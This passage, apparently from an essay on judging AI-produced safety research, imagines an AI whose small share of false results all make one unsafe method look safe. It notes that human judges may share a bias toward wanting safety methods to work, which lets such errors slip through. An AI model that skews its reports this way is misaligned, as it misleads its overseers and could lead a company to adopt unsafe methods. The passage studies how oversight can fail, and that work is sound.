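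The fourth claim allows for some mistakes by judges, but the kind of mistake matters. Suppose 1% of the AI's results are false. If these are scattered at random, other researchers will probably notice when they try to build on them, but if they all make the same unsafe method look safe, the company may adopt it. People who judge safety research are likely to share at least one bias that could cause this, because they would like new safety methods to work. A judge may be partly convinced by that wish without realizing it, and Bob would have to persuade her of this before he could win.
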